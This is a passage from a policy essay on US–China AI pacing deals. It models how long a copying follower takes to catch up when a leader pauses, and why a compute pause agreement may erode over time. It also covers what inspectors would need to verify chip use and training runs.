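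China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering," though Singer thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal that slows both sides. If the threat includes chip controls, their proposal conflicts with Amodei's plan to keep those controls in place during negotiations, since China would want something in return for slowing down.

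### Calendar lag and catch-up time

If Chinese models are six months behind, American developers may be able to stop for more than six months before losing their lead. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, explains that a follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader stops producing new things to copy. The catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead, can therefore be longer than the calendar lag.

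Let G be the gap in capability. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of it each month, a, and copying closes a fixed fraction of whatever remains, δ. The follower therefore advances at the speed

a + δG

If it was keeping pace with the leader, its calendar lag was G/(a + δG). Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, and reaches zero after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

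months. For a follower six months behind, the result depends on how much of its progress came from copying just before the leader stopped.

| Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time | Gap remaining after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 0% |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 21% |
| 80% | 12.1 months | 31% |
| 90% | 15.4 months | 34% |

At 80%, the leader could stop for a year before losing its lead, but it would lose half of that lead in under four months. For a government that needs a large lead, the safe delay is much shorter than the catch-up time.

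Nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* takes its six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. It then infers the copying share from those figures, getting 81% in a version where research speeds up over time. Because the 12 months are an assumption, they aren't evidence that the United States could safely stop for a year.

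The smooth formula also leaves out the theft of a model's weights, which would close most of the gap at once. A follower could keep learning from a leader that had stopped, because it might not yet have copied everything the leader knew. If the leader kept selling its models, the follower could also keep using them to write code and design experiments.

A leader can slow down and keep its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's example, this takes about 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader used 0.06%, the share that was best for three labs with no foreign rival, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months.

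tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, likewise argue that the important question is how big the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, based on China's own computing, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, and help from American models. They would concentrate on distillation, because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to reduce.

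Their division differs slightly from Gan's. Smuggled chips come from the United States, but they would keep working after American developers stopped, so in Gan's model they belong with the follower's own research. Distillation would help less as the follower caught up. Two followers that relied equally on the United States could therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up.

Security and chip controls can both lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example, halving the rate of copying extends it from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity extends it to 13.3. These changes differ in size and difficulty, so they don't show that security is the better policy. A 10% cut in either the rate of copying or the speed of the follower's own research adds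 about 0.6 months. By lengthening the catch-up time, security may both raise the stakes of a race and make it safer for the leader to slow down.

In the example, Gan also tests a rule similar to Amodei's waiting period, in which the leader's researchers must use an older model while the follower keeps racing. The rule reduces the leader's own risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader most in the last stages and lets the follower catch up when its systems are most dangerous. Limiting the leader's research compute throughout spreads the delay more evenly.

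### Why an agreement may run out

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could secretly catch up. Gan assumes that both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

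To see whether the agreement would last, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly gets ahead. A country that gets caught ends up in the race. If q is the chance of catching it in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q, so compliance is at least as good once q reaches about 32%. When inspections turn up cheating at a rate of m per month and there are w months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheater in time is

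q = 1 − e^(−mw)

As the time to respond (w) shrinks, monitoring (m) has to increase, which requires more inspections and raises the cost. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, so it will pay no more than that. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the agreement works only while countries have at least 6.9 months to respond, which is true until month 18.9. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If restarting research after discovering cheating takes two months, the agreement is safe only until month 10.9.

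The dates come from invented payoffs, so only the mechanism is useful for real negotiations. In Gan's other model, labs could slow down safely while their data centers kept growing. In this one, that growth gradually weakens the agreement, and it would stop weakening if research capacity stopped growing. A long pause would therefore need limits on new chips or increasingly strict inspections.

Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's hope that a large lead in computing would help bring China to cooperate on safety. Such a lead makes cheating easier to respond to. A follower with as much computing as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a large lead also gives the follower less reason to comply, because a follower that expects to lose the race anyway has more to gain by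 cheating. If the leader would get 60% of the control over the future in an open race, instead of half, the agreement would last only 2.9 months.

The agreement can last longer if it requires both countries to do the same safety research. In Gan's example, this extends it from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens afterwards. A 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish its system ends the danger from the other, but only to 79% if both finish.

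### What inspectors would have to check

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as his main case, would have each country declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. This would be fairly simple if a frontier model needed an enormous, dedicated data center.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would need about 18,000 to 42,000 H100s for six months at the utilization rates Denain and Wu assume. That is 1% to 2.5% of the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need a tenth as many chips, and a developer could hide it among chips serving customers.

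A secret program would usually be larger than its final training run. Going by Denain and Wu's estimates of what final runs cost, a cheater that had to redo all of the research might need four to ten times as many chips as the final run alone, which would make them easier to find. But a developer that had already tested its training recipe before pausing could skip most of that research, so verification is hardest against the developers that know the most.

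A cap on each company's total research computing would be harder to evade than a limit on single runs, because it would also count experiments. Lifland prefers such caps to rules based on how dangerous each model is. Inspectors enforcing a cap would need to know what the chips were doing, using logs, records of how a company divides its computing, or evaluators inside the company. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have called for tools to pace automated AI development, but Singer says the science of verification is at an early stage and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

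Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see how a developer trains its models. If that knowledge leaks, rivals can copy the leader's methods and catch up sooner, which gives the leader less reason to let inspectors in. Gan's model includes the monetary cost of monitoring but not this loss of secrecy. Evaluators that publish only their conclusions would limit the leak. If the United States and China couldn't find evaluators they both trusted, each would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centers.
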